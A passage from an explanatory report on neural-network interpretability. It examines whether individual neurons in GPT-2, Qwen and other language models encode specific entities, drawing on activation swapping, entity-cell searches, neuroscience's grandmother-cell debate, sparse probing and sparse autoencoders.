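- share of firings that are correct: 180 / 1,180 ≈ 15%

If the correct firings were the strongest, all of the top 20 texts would be about Harry Potter and the neuron would look perfect. It would also classify 99.9% of tokens correctly, but a neuron that never fired would do slightly better, at 99.98%. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.018%, or about one token in 5,500, for half of the neuron's firings to be correct.

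Two mediocre neurons can be much more informative together than either is alone. If a second neuron had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both would fire on about 162 of the 200 mentions and on about one other token. An observer who saw both fire and guessed that the token was a mention of Harry Potter would be right 99% of the time. Real neurons' mistakes are probably not independent, but this shows how GPT-2 could encode Harry Potter reliably even if no single neuron does.

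### Telling a character from his name

A neuron that fired on every "Harry Potter" and nothing else might still be responding only to the string of letters, rather than to the entity. To tell which it responds to, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

| What varies | Texts to compare | A neuron for the string | A neuron for the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entity has several names | "Harry Potter" and "the Boy Who Lived" | Fires only on the first | Fires on both |
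| One name fits several entities | "Potter" after a sentence about Hogwarts and after one about Peter Rabbit | Fires on both | Fires only after the first |
| The text describes an entity without naming it | "the boy with the lightning-shaped scar" and "the old wizard with the long white beard" | Fires on neither | Fires only on the first |

The last row needs two descriptions from similar stories, because a neuron for fantasy fiction would fire on any boy wizard. We also need to check that GPT-2 can identify the character from the description, for example by testing whether it continues the text with his name. If it can't, we can't conclude anything about how the model encodes him from a neuron that doesn't fire.

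Neuroscientists used similar controls in a 2005 study of a neuron in a person's hippocampus. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) recounts that the neuron fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors. The interpretation is still disputed, and one of the researchers who ran the study has since expressed doubts about this line of work. But the design rules out the possibility that the neuron responded only to one photograph or to the letters of her name. GPT-2 takes in only text, so a similar test would have to vary the wording instead.

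Huang and colleagues' definition of a concept includes descriptions, so "the year before 2002" is a member of the concept "years between 2000 and 2003". But they asked GPT-3.5 for examples of one or two words, so their audit provides little evidence about entities that a text describes without naming.

### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron could pass all of these controls and still have no effect on what GPT-2 writes. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they moved activations from one prompt to another. With prompts about capital cities, for example, it works like this:

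1. GPT-2 XL processes "The capital of France is", and the researchers record the activations of the neurons they want to test.
2. The model then processes "The capital of Canada is", but the researchers overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values.
3. If those neurons carry the identity of the country, the model should now answer "Paris" instead of "Ottawa".

The success rate is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the answer expected after the swap. Each task had 256 random pairs, made from at least 30 items that GPT-2 XL answered correctly before any intervention.

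The tasks covered numbers, verbs, places, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. These concepts account for 27% of the labels in OpenAI's catalogue. For places, the model had to name a country's capital or the city where a landmark such as the CN Tower stands. For people, it had to choose the right pronoun after a first name or complete sentences such as "Kay Ivey was the governor of". Other tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming the next day of the week.

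The researchers swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer or group of layers. They chose which to swap first by the scores of OpenAI's labels for the concept, at random, or by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant tokens. Success rates rose with the number of neurons swapped on every task. Swapping neurons with the right labels worked about as well as swapping random ones, except on numbers, where it worked better. Swapping neurons that fired selectively worked far better than either. In the first layer, the most selective 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

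The researchers conclude that the labels, apart from those about numbers, are no better than chance as a guide to which neurons to edit. This seems right for anyone who wants to change what GPT-2 says about Canada. But a neuron can fail this test and still matter to the model. Suppose a neuron fires equally on every country, and later layers use it to predict that a place name will follow. Swapping its activation for France with its activation for Canada would change nothing, because the two are the same. The test measures whether neurons distinguish one country from another, which a label such as "locations" does not imply.

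Swapping only a neuron reserved for one country would probably fail too. Switching on a France neuron would leave any neurons for Canada active, so signals for both countries would be present. The result therefore counts against the idea that neurons labelled for places store which place is mentioned, but it leaves open whether GPT-2 has a few neurons for individual countries that nobody labelled as such.

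### A single neuron that predicts " an"

Single neurons in GPT-2 can have a large effect on the output. The clearest example is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large. A team found it in early 2023 while investigating how the model chooses between "a" and "an", a choice that depends on a word the model has not yet written.

The team found a prompt about picking an apple after which GPT-2 Large gave the token " an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made it predict " a". They then ran the lemon prompt while restoring activations from the apple prompt, one neuron at a time. If d is the score of " an" minus the score of " a", the effect of restoring a neuron is

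recovery = (d after restoring − d for lemon) / (d for apple − d for lemon)

Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference. Restoring all 5,120 neurons in the layer recovered 49%, so the other neurons together added nothing.

Two further checks suggest that this result holds beyond the one prompt. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations " an" was always its top prediction. The neuron's output weights also point strongly towards the token " an", more than towards any other token, so when the neuron fires, it adds a vector close to that direction to the residual stream, which directly raises the token's score.

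This neuron succeeds where those in the audit fail partly because of how the team found it. They started from an effect on the output and searched a whole layer for its cause, while the audit started from labels that GPT-4 had written without looking at effects. The team also used a more lenient measure. If d were 2 for apple and −2 for lemon, a recovery of 50% would bring d to 0, a tie between the two tokens. The audit counts only changed answers, so it might have scored the same intervention as a failure.

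The " an" neuron also has a simpler task than a neuron for an entity would. It can raise the score of " an" by pushing the residual stream in one fixed direction. But after a prompt about Harry Potter, the right continuation might be "Hogwarts", "Hermione" or "wand", depending on the question. A late neuron that always raised the scores of all three would often promote the wrong word. A useful Harry Potter neuron would have to fire earlier and add information to the residual stream that later layers could combine with the rest of the prompt, so its effect would depend on many other components.

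Frequency probably matters too. The word occurred about 12,000 times in those 10 million tokens, or once every 830 tokens, so the model had many chances during training to improve its prediction. Very few characters are mentioned that often.

Larger models also have single neurons with strong effects on simple outputs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four newer models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct a single neuron accounted for 52.7%. Here too, the model has to choose between two kinds of answer, and the same neuron can help make that choice regardless of the statement's topic.

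### Could redundancy hide a neuron's contribution?

Near-duplicate neurons are one reason removing or swapping a neuron may change little. Another is that the rest of the network can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B, another attention layer then had a larger effect on the output than before.

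In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the same phenomenon for individual attention heads in several models, including GPT-2 small and medium. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3, so someone who measured only the effect of removal would underestimate the head's direct contribution. In their experiments, the compensation was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it was so large that removing a head improved the prediction.

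Such redundancy weakens the argument that a neuron is unimportant because removing it changed little, but it does not justify the labels in the audit. Huang and colleagues swapped large groups of neurons as well as small ones. If the neurons labelled for places were copies of one another, swapping them together should have worked better than swapping a random group of the same size. It didn't, although swapping the neurons that fired selectively did. Redundancy could explain this only if most of the copies were among the neurons without the label, and then the labels would still be a poor guide to where GPT-2 stores places.

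Compensation also doesn't prove that the model holds a second copy of the information. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the signal in the intact model. When the signal is removed, they stop counteracting it, which looks like a repair. They tested this in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Of the ten attention heads that their intervention could affect, seven behaved this way. So if ablating a candidate Harry Potter neuron changed little, another neuron might hold the same information, or a component that normally counteracts the neuron might have become less active.

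Researchers can look for real backups by removing the main components and then testing the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for known circuits, including one in GPT-2 small, and finds components whose removal matters only once the main circuit is gone. For Harry Potter, researchers would ablate the best candidate neuron, search again for neurons that affect answers about him, and repeat until the model no longer correctly answered where he went to school. This kind of search starts from one entity and its effect on the output, as the hackathon team started from " an". Recent work on entity cells in newer models takes a similar approach.

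## Can a single neuron give access to one person or place?

Neuroscientists asked this question about the brain long before it was asked about language models. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT a made-up story about a Russian neurosurgeon who erased a patient's concept of "mother" by destroying the several thousand neurons that represented it, then turned to the neurons for "grandmother". "Grandmother cell" became the name for a neuron that represents one particular person or thing. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had seriously proposed such neurons in 1967, but the idea was mostly brought up by critics, who thought the brain spreads each concept over many cells.

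The name "grandmother cell" covers two separate claims, one about how many neurons represent grandmother and one about how many things each of those neurons represents. Even Lettvin's story allowed for thousands of neurons representing her. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a strict version of the second claim from Bowers, who holds that a neuron codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else.

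### Neurons for Jennifer Aniston and the Sydney Opera House

The best human evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find out where the seizures start. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues showed eight such patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects while recording from the hippocampus and nearby regions. In a first session, they identified pictures that made a neuron respond. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. They recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a few neighbours that the electrode cannot tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to the same person, building, animal or object across different pictures.

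One neuron responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. The Halle Berry neuron described earlier, from the same study, did not respond to pictures of someone else as Catwoman.

The most informative case may be a unit that responded to the Sydney Opera House, the written words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's activity matched what the patient took the building to be. A similar shape could explain the response to both buildings, but not the response to the words. But only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded to both a picture and the matching name.

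Quian Quiroga and colleagues still rejected the idea that each neuron codes for only one person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. When the team tested the Aniston neuron again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The team could also show only about 90 pictures in a half-hour session, a tiny part of what a patient can recognise, yet they kept finding pictures that neurons responded to. That would be unlikely if each neuron responded to just one thing out of thousands.

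Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. Let α be the fraction of all recognisable things to which a neuron responds. If the neuron responds to s of the S pictures in an experiment, and every value of α was equally likely beforehand, the probability of each value is now proportional to

αˢ · (1 − α)^(S − s)

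If a neuron responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of α, the fraction of things it responds to, is 1%. In a person who recognises 20,000 things, that neuron would respond to 200 of them, even though it looks like a grandmother cell, which responds to only one person or thing.

Across 1,425 units from 11 patients, α averaged 0.54%. The region has about a billion neurons, so roughly 5 million would respond to a typical picture. Each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things an adult recognises. Waydo and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, partly because many neurons near an electrode stay silent and the pictures showed things the patients knew well.

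Neuroscientists call this arrangement *sparse coding*, in which each thing activates a small fraction of neurons and each neuron responds to a small fraction of things. By the definitions used here, a neuron that responds to 100 things including Jennifer Aniston does not encode her, but a few such neurons together could, like the two imperfect Harry Potter neurons described earlier. If each neuron responded independently to 0.54% of 20,000 things, two neurons that both respond to Aniston would both respond to an average of 20,000 × 0.0054² ≈ 0.6 other things. Real neurons are less independent, as the response to Kudrow suggests, so telling the two actresses apart would probably take more than two.

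Not everyone accepts the distinction between sparse coding and grandmother cells. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, Barwich writes that grandmother cells never became a success and presents sparse coding as what replaced them. A published commentary on it argues that if one neuron's activity has a meaning, that neuron cannot be part of a population code, so the cells said to use sparse coding are grandmother cells under another name. This argument seems too quick, because an observer can learn a great deal from one neuron's activity about who is in a picture without being able to identify the person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues claim only that a very small number of neurons would be enough to do that.

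In 2021, OpenAI researchers described the first well-known artificial parallel, a "Spider-Man neuron" in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Like the neuron for Aniston and Kudrow, it responded to a group of related things: photographs and drawings of the character, pictures of spiders, and images of the word "spider".

### Neurons for facts

GPT-2 has no photographs to recognise, so a language model's knowledge of an entity shows mainly in the facts it can produce. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, the Google model mentioned earlier. The version they used has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, exactly as many as GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron by its contribution to the right answer. If a₀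 is the neuron's normal activation and P(a) is the probability of "Dublin" when its activation is a, the score is

score = a₀ · ∫₀¹ P′(t · a₀) dt

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. Since only this activation varies, the integral works out to P(a₀) − P(0), the probability that the answer gains as the neuron goes from zero to its normal activation. The team approximated it in 20 steps.

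A neuron might score highly only because of how one sentence is worded. The researchers therefore wrote each fact in several ways and kept the neurons that scored highly in most versions, adjusting the cutoff until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop is relative, so an answer with a probability of 50% would fall to about 35% and might still rank first. The team also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and adding a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

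These neurons respond to a fact about Ireland, not to Ireland alone. Dai and colleagues measured them at the blank where BERT predicts the answer, and found most of them in the top layers. On web texts that mentioned both entities of a fact, with the answer blanked out, their average activation was 0.485. On texts that mentioned only the first entity, it was 0.019, barely above the level for random text. The neurons also depend partly on the type of fact. Two facts of the same type, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none.

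Meng and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL itself, with a method they called causal tracing:

1. GPT-2 XL processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save its internal vectors.
2. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model no longer favours "Seattle".
3. They restore one saved vector at a time and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

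Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, summarise the resulting picture as two stages, in which a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model retrieves the fact and attention near the top copies it to the position where the model predicts the answer. This fits what we know about GPT-2, since only attention can move information from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. But causal tracing restores whole vectors, so it identifies layers and positions rather than individual neurons. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on it, likewise adjusts the output weights of a whole layer and does not depend on any single neuron.

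Later work questioned both methods. Hase and colleagues (2023) found discrepancies between causal tracing results and the effects of ROME edits, so a successful edit is weaker evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Niu and colleagues also report that Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits carry over to related questions. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, for example, the model should say he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Edited models passed such tests only about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple paraphrases.

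Niu and colleagues added two requirements. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also give Rome as Canada's capital, and an edit about "toothache" should extend to "tooth pain". The editing method ROME failed both tests. They then applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar and found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Changing the neurons' activations shifted the probabilities but seldom changed the top answer. They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge.

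The grammar result shows that the search finds neurons for any regularity in the output, so a successful search is weak evidence of a stored fact. The symmetry test is harder to interpret, because a model could store "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately and fail the test even if each had its own neuron. The main limitation for our question is that all these methods look for facts rather than people or places. A model could store fifty facts about Barack Obama in different places and still use a single neuron to identify him.

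### The search for entity cells

Yona and colleagues looked for such neurons, which they call entity cells. They started with 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of questions drawn from Wikidata. These were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. For each entity, they wrote prompts that keep the name but vary the attribute, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". A neuron for the entity should respond to all of its prompts, not only those about one fact.

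Activations vary widely between neurons, so the researchers first put them on a common scale. They ran 399 generic prompts to get each neuron's average activation μ and standard deviation σ, and converted its activation a at the last token of the name to

z = (a − μ) / σ

A z of 5 means that the activation is five standard deviations above the neuron's average. The stability score then combines the values of z from the different prompts about one entity:

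S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with z values of 9, 10 and 11 scores about 122. One with values of 2, 10 and 18 has the same mean but scores only about 15, because its activation depends more on the rest of the prompt. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity.

This score does not compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that fired equally on every famous name could rank first for all 200. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the search instead picked 197 different neurons for the 200 entities. The search covered all 28 layers, but 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Since they are so near the input, they probably help to identify the name before later layers look up facts about it.

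### Reversing one neuron and switching it on

To test whether the model uses a candidate neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measured how well the model recalled facts about the entity. On their scale, 1 means intact recall, and a score near 0 means the model does about as well as with a name it has never seen. When they multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron (number 10941 in layer 2) by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

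Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 is a much stronger intervention than removing the neuron. If its normal activation is 10, setting it to zero subtracts 10 times its output vector from the residual stream. Multiplying by −3 changes the activation to −30, which subtracts 40 times that vector and so pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. The result shows that this direction matters for recalling facts about Obama and much less for recalling facts about Trump. The model might still recall facts about Obama if the neuron were only set to zero, because other neurons might be enough.

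Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, meaning that reversing the neuron caused a substantial loss for its entity without disrupting the model in general. Neurons for 56 of 82 places passed, but only 26 of 48 for people. The few fictional or legendary characters had mixed results. The neuron for Thor passed, while those for King Arthur and Iron Man did not.

The injection test asks whether one neuron can stand in for a name. It works like this for a question about Obama's wife:

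1. The researchers replace his name with a placeholder, giving "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. At the position of "X", they set the model's internal state to its average over many entities. The model now has a sign that some entity belongs there, but not which one.
3. They set the Obama neuron to a value based on its activation in prompts that name him.
4. They check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

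Even with the names in place, the model passed this check on only 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities, so the researchers tested injection on those 109. Injecting the right neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for either the average state alone or a neuron for a different entity. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in this test, and using the five best neurons raised that only to 42.

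This is much stronger evidence than a label based on the texts that activate a neuron most. Qwen2.5-7B uses these neurons in this report's sense, because altering one changes the answers as we would expect if it represented its entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that the Obama neuron moves the computation towards a state for Obama, and that later parts of the model then retrieve "Michelle" or "Hawaii" depending on the question, so the neuron need not contain those facts itself.

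The 63.3% is probably too high, however. The researchers controlled the strength of the injection with a factor k:

injected activation = average + k · (value for the entity − average)

Yona and colleagues tried nine factors between 1 and 200 for each entity and reported the best. If a neuron's average is 1 and its value for Obama is 6, a factor of 200 gives an activation of 1,001, far beyond what ordinary text would produce. They acknowledge that choosing the factor for each entity is optimistic and call using a fixed factor an important next step. Scoring only the first token is also lenient, because "United" would count as correct for "United States" even if the model was about to write "United Kingdom".

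They also acknowledge that using only two prompts per entity can make the results unstable. With two prompts, the standard deviation in the stability score is half the difference between the two values of z. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 would therefore score about 1,800, while one with values of 10 and 11 would score about 220. In a model with roughly half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal values by chance. This could explain some of the 69 candidates that failed the suppression test, and a better search might find neurons for those entities.

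### Do the neurons identify an entity or a word?

Yona and colleagues argue that entity cells provide access to a "canonical" identity that stays the same whichever name the text uses. They repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. A neuron that responded only to one string of letters would not behave this way. But the evidence for each kind of change comes from a single example. All three also vary the name while keeping the entity fixed, and the authors report no test in which several entities share one name.

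The paper's own list of neurons provides a rough version of that test. In four pairs, the full name of one entity is also the last word of another's:

| Shorter name | Longer name | Same neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| Troy | Helen of Troy | Yes |
| Madrid | Atlético de Madrid | Yes |
| Japan | Empire of Japan | Yes |
| Mexico | New Mexico | No |

Only three pairs of entities in the list share a neuron: Helen of Troy and Troy, Atlético de Madrid and Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The last pair is the same country at different times, but the other two pair a woman and a football club with cities. Since the researchers measured activations at the last token of each name, the simplest explanation is that these neurons respond mainly to "Troy", "Madrid" and "Japan", whatever comes before.

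The neuron for Madrid passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so reversing it impairs recall about two entities. The test can miss this kind of overlap. Trump is a useful control for Obama, but their names are spelled very differently. A stricter control for Madrid would be Real Madrid or another entity whose name ends in the same word.

The last pair shows that "New" can make a difference, so some of these neurons probably respond to a whole name. But the search returned different neurons for "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam", which concern the same figure, as we would expect if the last word mattered more than the person. Neither pair is conclusive, because the search can return the wrong neuron and "Jesus in Islam" is arguably a topic rather than a person.

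Many other names in the list do not identify a single entity. "Up", "Drive", "Friends" and "It" are films or series, but a prompt such as "The origin of Friends" does little to indicate the television series. "Georgia" could be a country or a US state. A neuron that the search found from these prompts can hardly distinguish between things that share a name. Yona and colleagues did not run the other controls described earlier, which use context to show which Potter is meant or describe a character without naming him.

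The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than canonical identity. Qwen2.5-7B has neurons in its early layers that respond to many written forms of a name and give access to facts about the person or place it refers to. Some of these neurons respond to several entities whose names end the same way, such as Madrid and its football club. The Aniston neuron similarly responded to Kudrow, who acted in the same television series, but a shared word is a more direct connection than a shared series.

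### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues ran their search on seven models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training to follow instructions, kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. This shows that the neurons persist through such training, but it is not an independent replication, because the Instruct model started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the family, the candidates were again in early layers but the effects were weaker. The comparison of Obama and Trump was so noisy in this model that the researchers also reported a comparison of London and Paris.

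Models from other developers did worse. The table shows how many of the 200 candidates passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed an injection test. This version of the injection test used up to five neurons. A candidate passed if the right answer's probability was at least 30% of what it was with the name present and clearly higher than in the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
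|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Changing the form of a name also disturbed the search more in the four models outside the Qwen family, where the search returned the same top neuron in only 30 to 50% of attempts. In OLMo-7B, reversing a neuron also impaired recall about the control entity. All of these models are similar in size, so the number of neurons cannot explain the differences. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of training text might explain them. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

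They did not test GPT-2, and we can't assume that it resembles Qwen2.5-7B more than it resembles Llama or Mistral. GPT-2 was trained on far less text, so each name appeared less often and reserving a neuron for it would have improved the model's predictions less. The search would be easy to run on GPT-2 XL, since it needs only activations and a list of names. The suppression test would need a change, because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, never gives a value below about −0.17. Multiplying a strong activation by −3 would put a neuron in a state that no text can produce, so setting the neuron to its average activation would be a fairer test.

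For 195 of the 200 entities, the search in Llama-3.1-8B found no neuron that passed both tests. The search may have missed neurons for some of these entities. But the model answers questions about many of them, so it probably identifies most of them through patterns across many neurons.

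## How is an entity encoded when no neuron is reserved for it?

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, too few for every entity to have its own, so most entities have to share neurons. The 3,072 neurons in one layer form about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion groups of three, so every entity could in principle have its own combination. But the combinations overlap, which makes them hard to read.

### Three entities on two neurons

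Take a layer with two neurons that has to represent three entities. When one of them is present, the activations are:

A = (1, 0)  B = (0, 1)  C = (0.7, 0.7)

Each entity has its own direction, or feature, so two neurons encode three features, which is called superposition. Neuron 1 responds to both A and C. If A is Gandalf and C is Toronto, neuron 1 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things.

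An entity can also be present more weakly, for example because the text is ambiguous. At 70% of its usual strength, A gives (0.7, 0), and neuron 1 then has exactly the same activation as it does for C. Looking at both neurons solves the problem. We take the dot product of the activations with each entity's direction and choose the largest:

| What is present | Activations | Dot product with A | With B | With C | Largest |
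|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | A |
| A, weakly | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | A |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | B |
| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | C |
| A and B together | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | C (wrong) |

The method works as long as only one entity is present at a time.

A neuron in a later layer can make this comparison, since its activation starts from a dot product. If we ignore the residual stream in between, a neuron with input weights (7, 7) and a bias of −8 has an activation of GELU(1.8) ≈ 1.74 for C, but only GELU(−1) ≈ −0.16 for A or B. The large weights widen the gap between C and the others, and the negative bias pushes the neuron's input for A or B below zero. But the neuron also fires when A and B occur together without C.

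With only two neurons, the third direction has to lie close to the other two, but more dimensions leave much more space. If we drew 20,000 directions at random in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, only about two of the 200 million pairs would have a cosine similarity above 0.2. Small overlaps still add up, though. With 70 of these features active at full strength, the reading for an absent feature would typically be off by √(70/768) ≈ 0.3, compared with a reading of about 1 for a present feature. With 700 active, the typical error would be 0.95, and we could hardly tell whether a feature was present. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once.

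For a single neuron, encoding is now a matter of degree. If A, B and C are equally common and we see only that neuron 1 is firing, we can rule out B, and the probability of C rises from a third to a half. Neuron 1 *partially encodes* C, in the sense that its activation is evidence for C but we need other neurons to be sure. Ablating neuron 1 by setting it to zero would turn C into (0, 0.7), which looks like a weak B, and erase A altogether. So a neuron whose ablation affects several unrelated entities may still be part of how the model encodes each of them.

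### How many neurons does a classifier need?

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in real models with a method called sparse probing. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k neurons:

1. The researchers label text for some property, such as being in French, and record the activations of every neuron in a layer.
2. They select k neurons that are informative about the property.
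3. They train a classifier that predicts the property if w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k + b is above zero, where the a's are the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. They test it on new text and repeat the procedure with different values of k, from 256 down to 1.

If a probe that reads one neuron detects a property as well as a probe that reads 256, that property may have a neuron of its own. The team tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's design is similar to GPT-2's, but it was trained on different text, and the team did not test GPT-2 itself.

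A single neuron often encoded a property of a whole passage, such as being in French, being a US patent document or being code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which use the same word. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. Doing the same to one such neuron in the largest model raised the error by only 0.2%.

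The results for two-word phrases were different. The researchers chose 21 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something else when they occur apart. Many individual neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from others that shared one of its words. But in a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Three neurons that fired on "social security" each fired on many other phrases too, but mostly different ones. When the researchers added up the three activations, the total was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else.

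This matters for names because the model has to assemble a phrase like "Harry Potter" from separate tokens. Gurnee and colleagues argue that phrases are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any token. The model never has to represent "Harry Potter" and "Beatrix Potter" at the same position, so it avoids the error in the last row of the table above. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases mainly in the first quarter of the layers, as we would expect if early neurons pick phrases out of overlapping signals.

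A probe that needs several neurons does not prove superposition, though. Some neurons in the study tracked a person's gender, and others tracked whether the person was alive. A model could encode a living female footballer with three neurons, one for each property, and none of them would have to be polysemantic. It could also encode Harry Potter as male, British, fictional and a wizard. But Ron Weasley has all four properties too, so the model would need something more to distinguish them.

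Probes for people can also misidentify what a neuron responds to, because a probe can only learn the distinctions that its examples require. If the examples contrast politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will separate them well. Neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in one sport turned out to respond to the sport in general, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

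### Finding features without labels

Sparse probing finds only what researchers think to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of features, called a dictionary, from the activations alone. It converts a vector x from the model into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training minimises

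‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

If a dictionary contained the directions A, B and C from the example, it could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) exactly as either 0.7 · A + 0.7 · B or 1 · C. Training penalises total activity, which is 1.4 for the first option and 1 for the second, so it favours C. That is correct if the text mentioned C, but training would also favour C if the text had mentioned A and B together.

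Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released twelve of these dictionaries, one for the residual stream before each layer. Each has 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the stream. Depending on the layer, between 12 and 71 features are active at a typical token. When the reconstruction replaces the real stream, GPT-2's loss (its average prediction error) rises from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. A commenter on the post estimated that an increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. The features therefore capture most of the information GPT-2 small uses, but the information they omit also affects its predictions.

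### Potter, Watson and Gandalf

For each feature, Neuronpedia lists the tokens whose scores rise most when the feature is active. These lists come from the model's weights, so readers can use them to check the automatic labels.

One feature at layer 0 has labels about the Harry Potter series. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes the token "Potter" most, followed by "Weasley", "Malfoy" and "Rowling". The dictionary is applied to the residual stream before the first attention step, where, as Bloom notes, the stream is "just the embeddings". At that point the vector for "Potter" is the same after "Harry" as after "Beatrix", apart from any difference in position, so the feature responds to the token whether or not the text is about the books. It probably promotes "Weasley" because GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score them, and training gave "Potter" and "Weasley"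 similar vectors.

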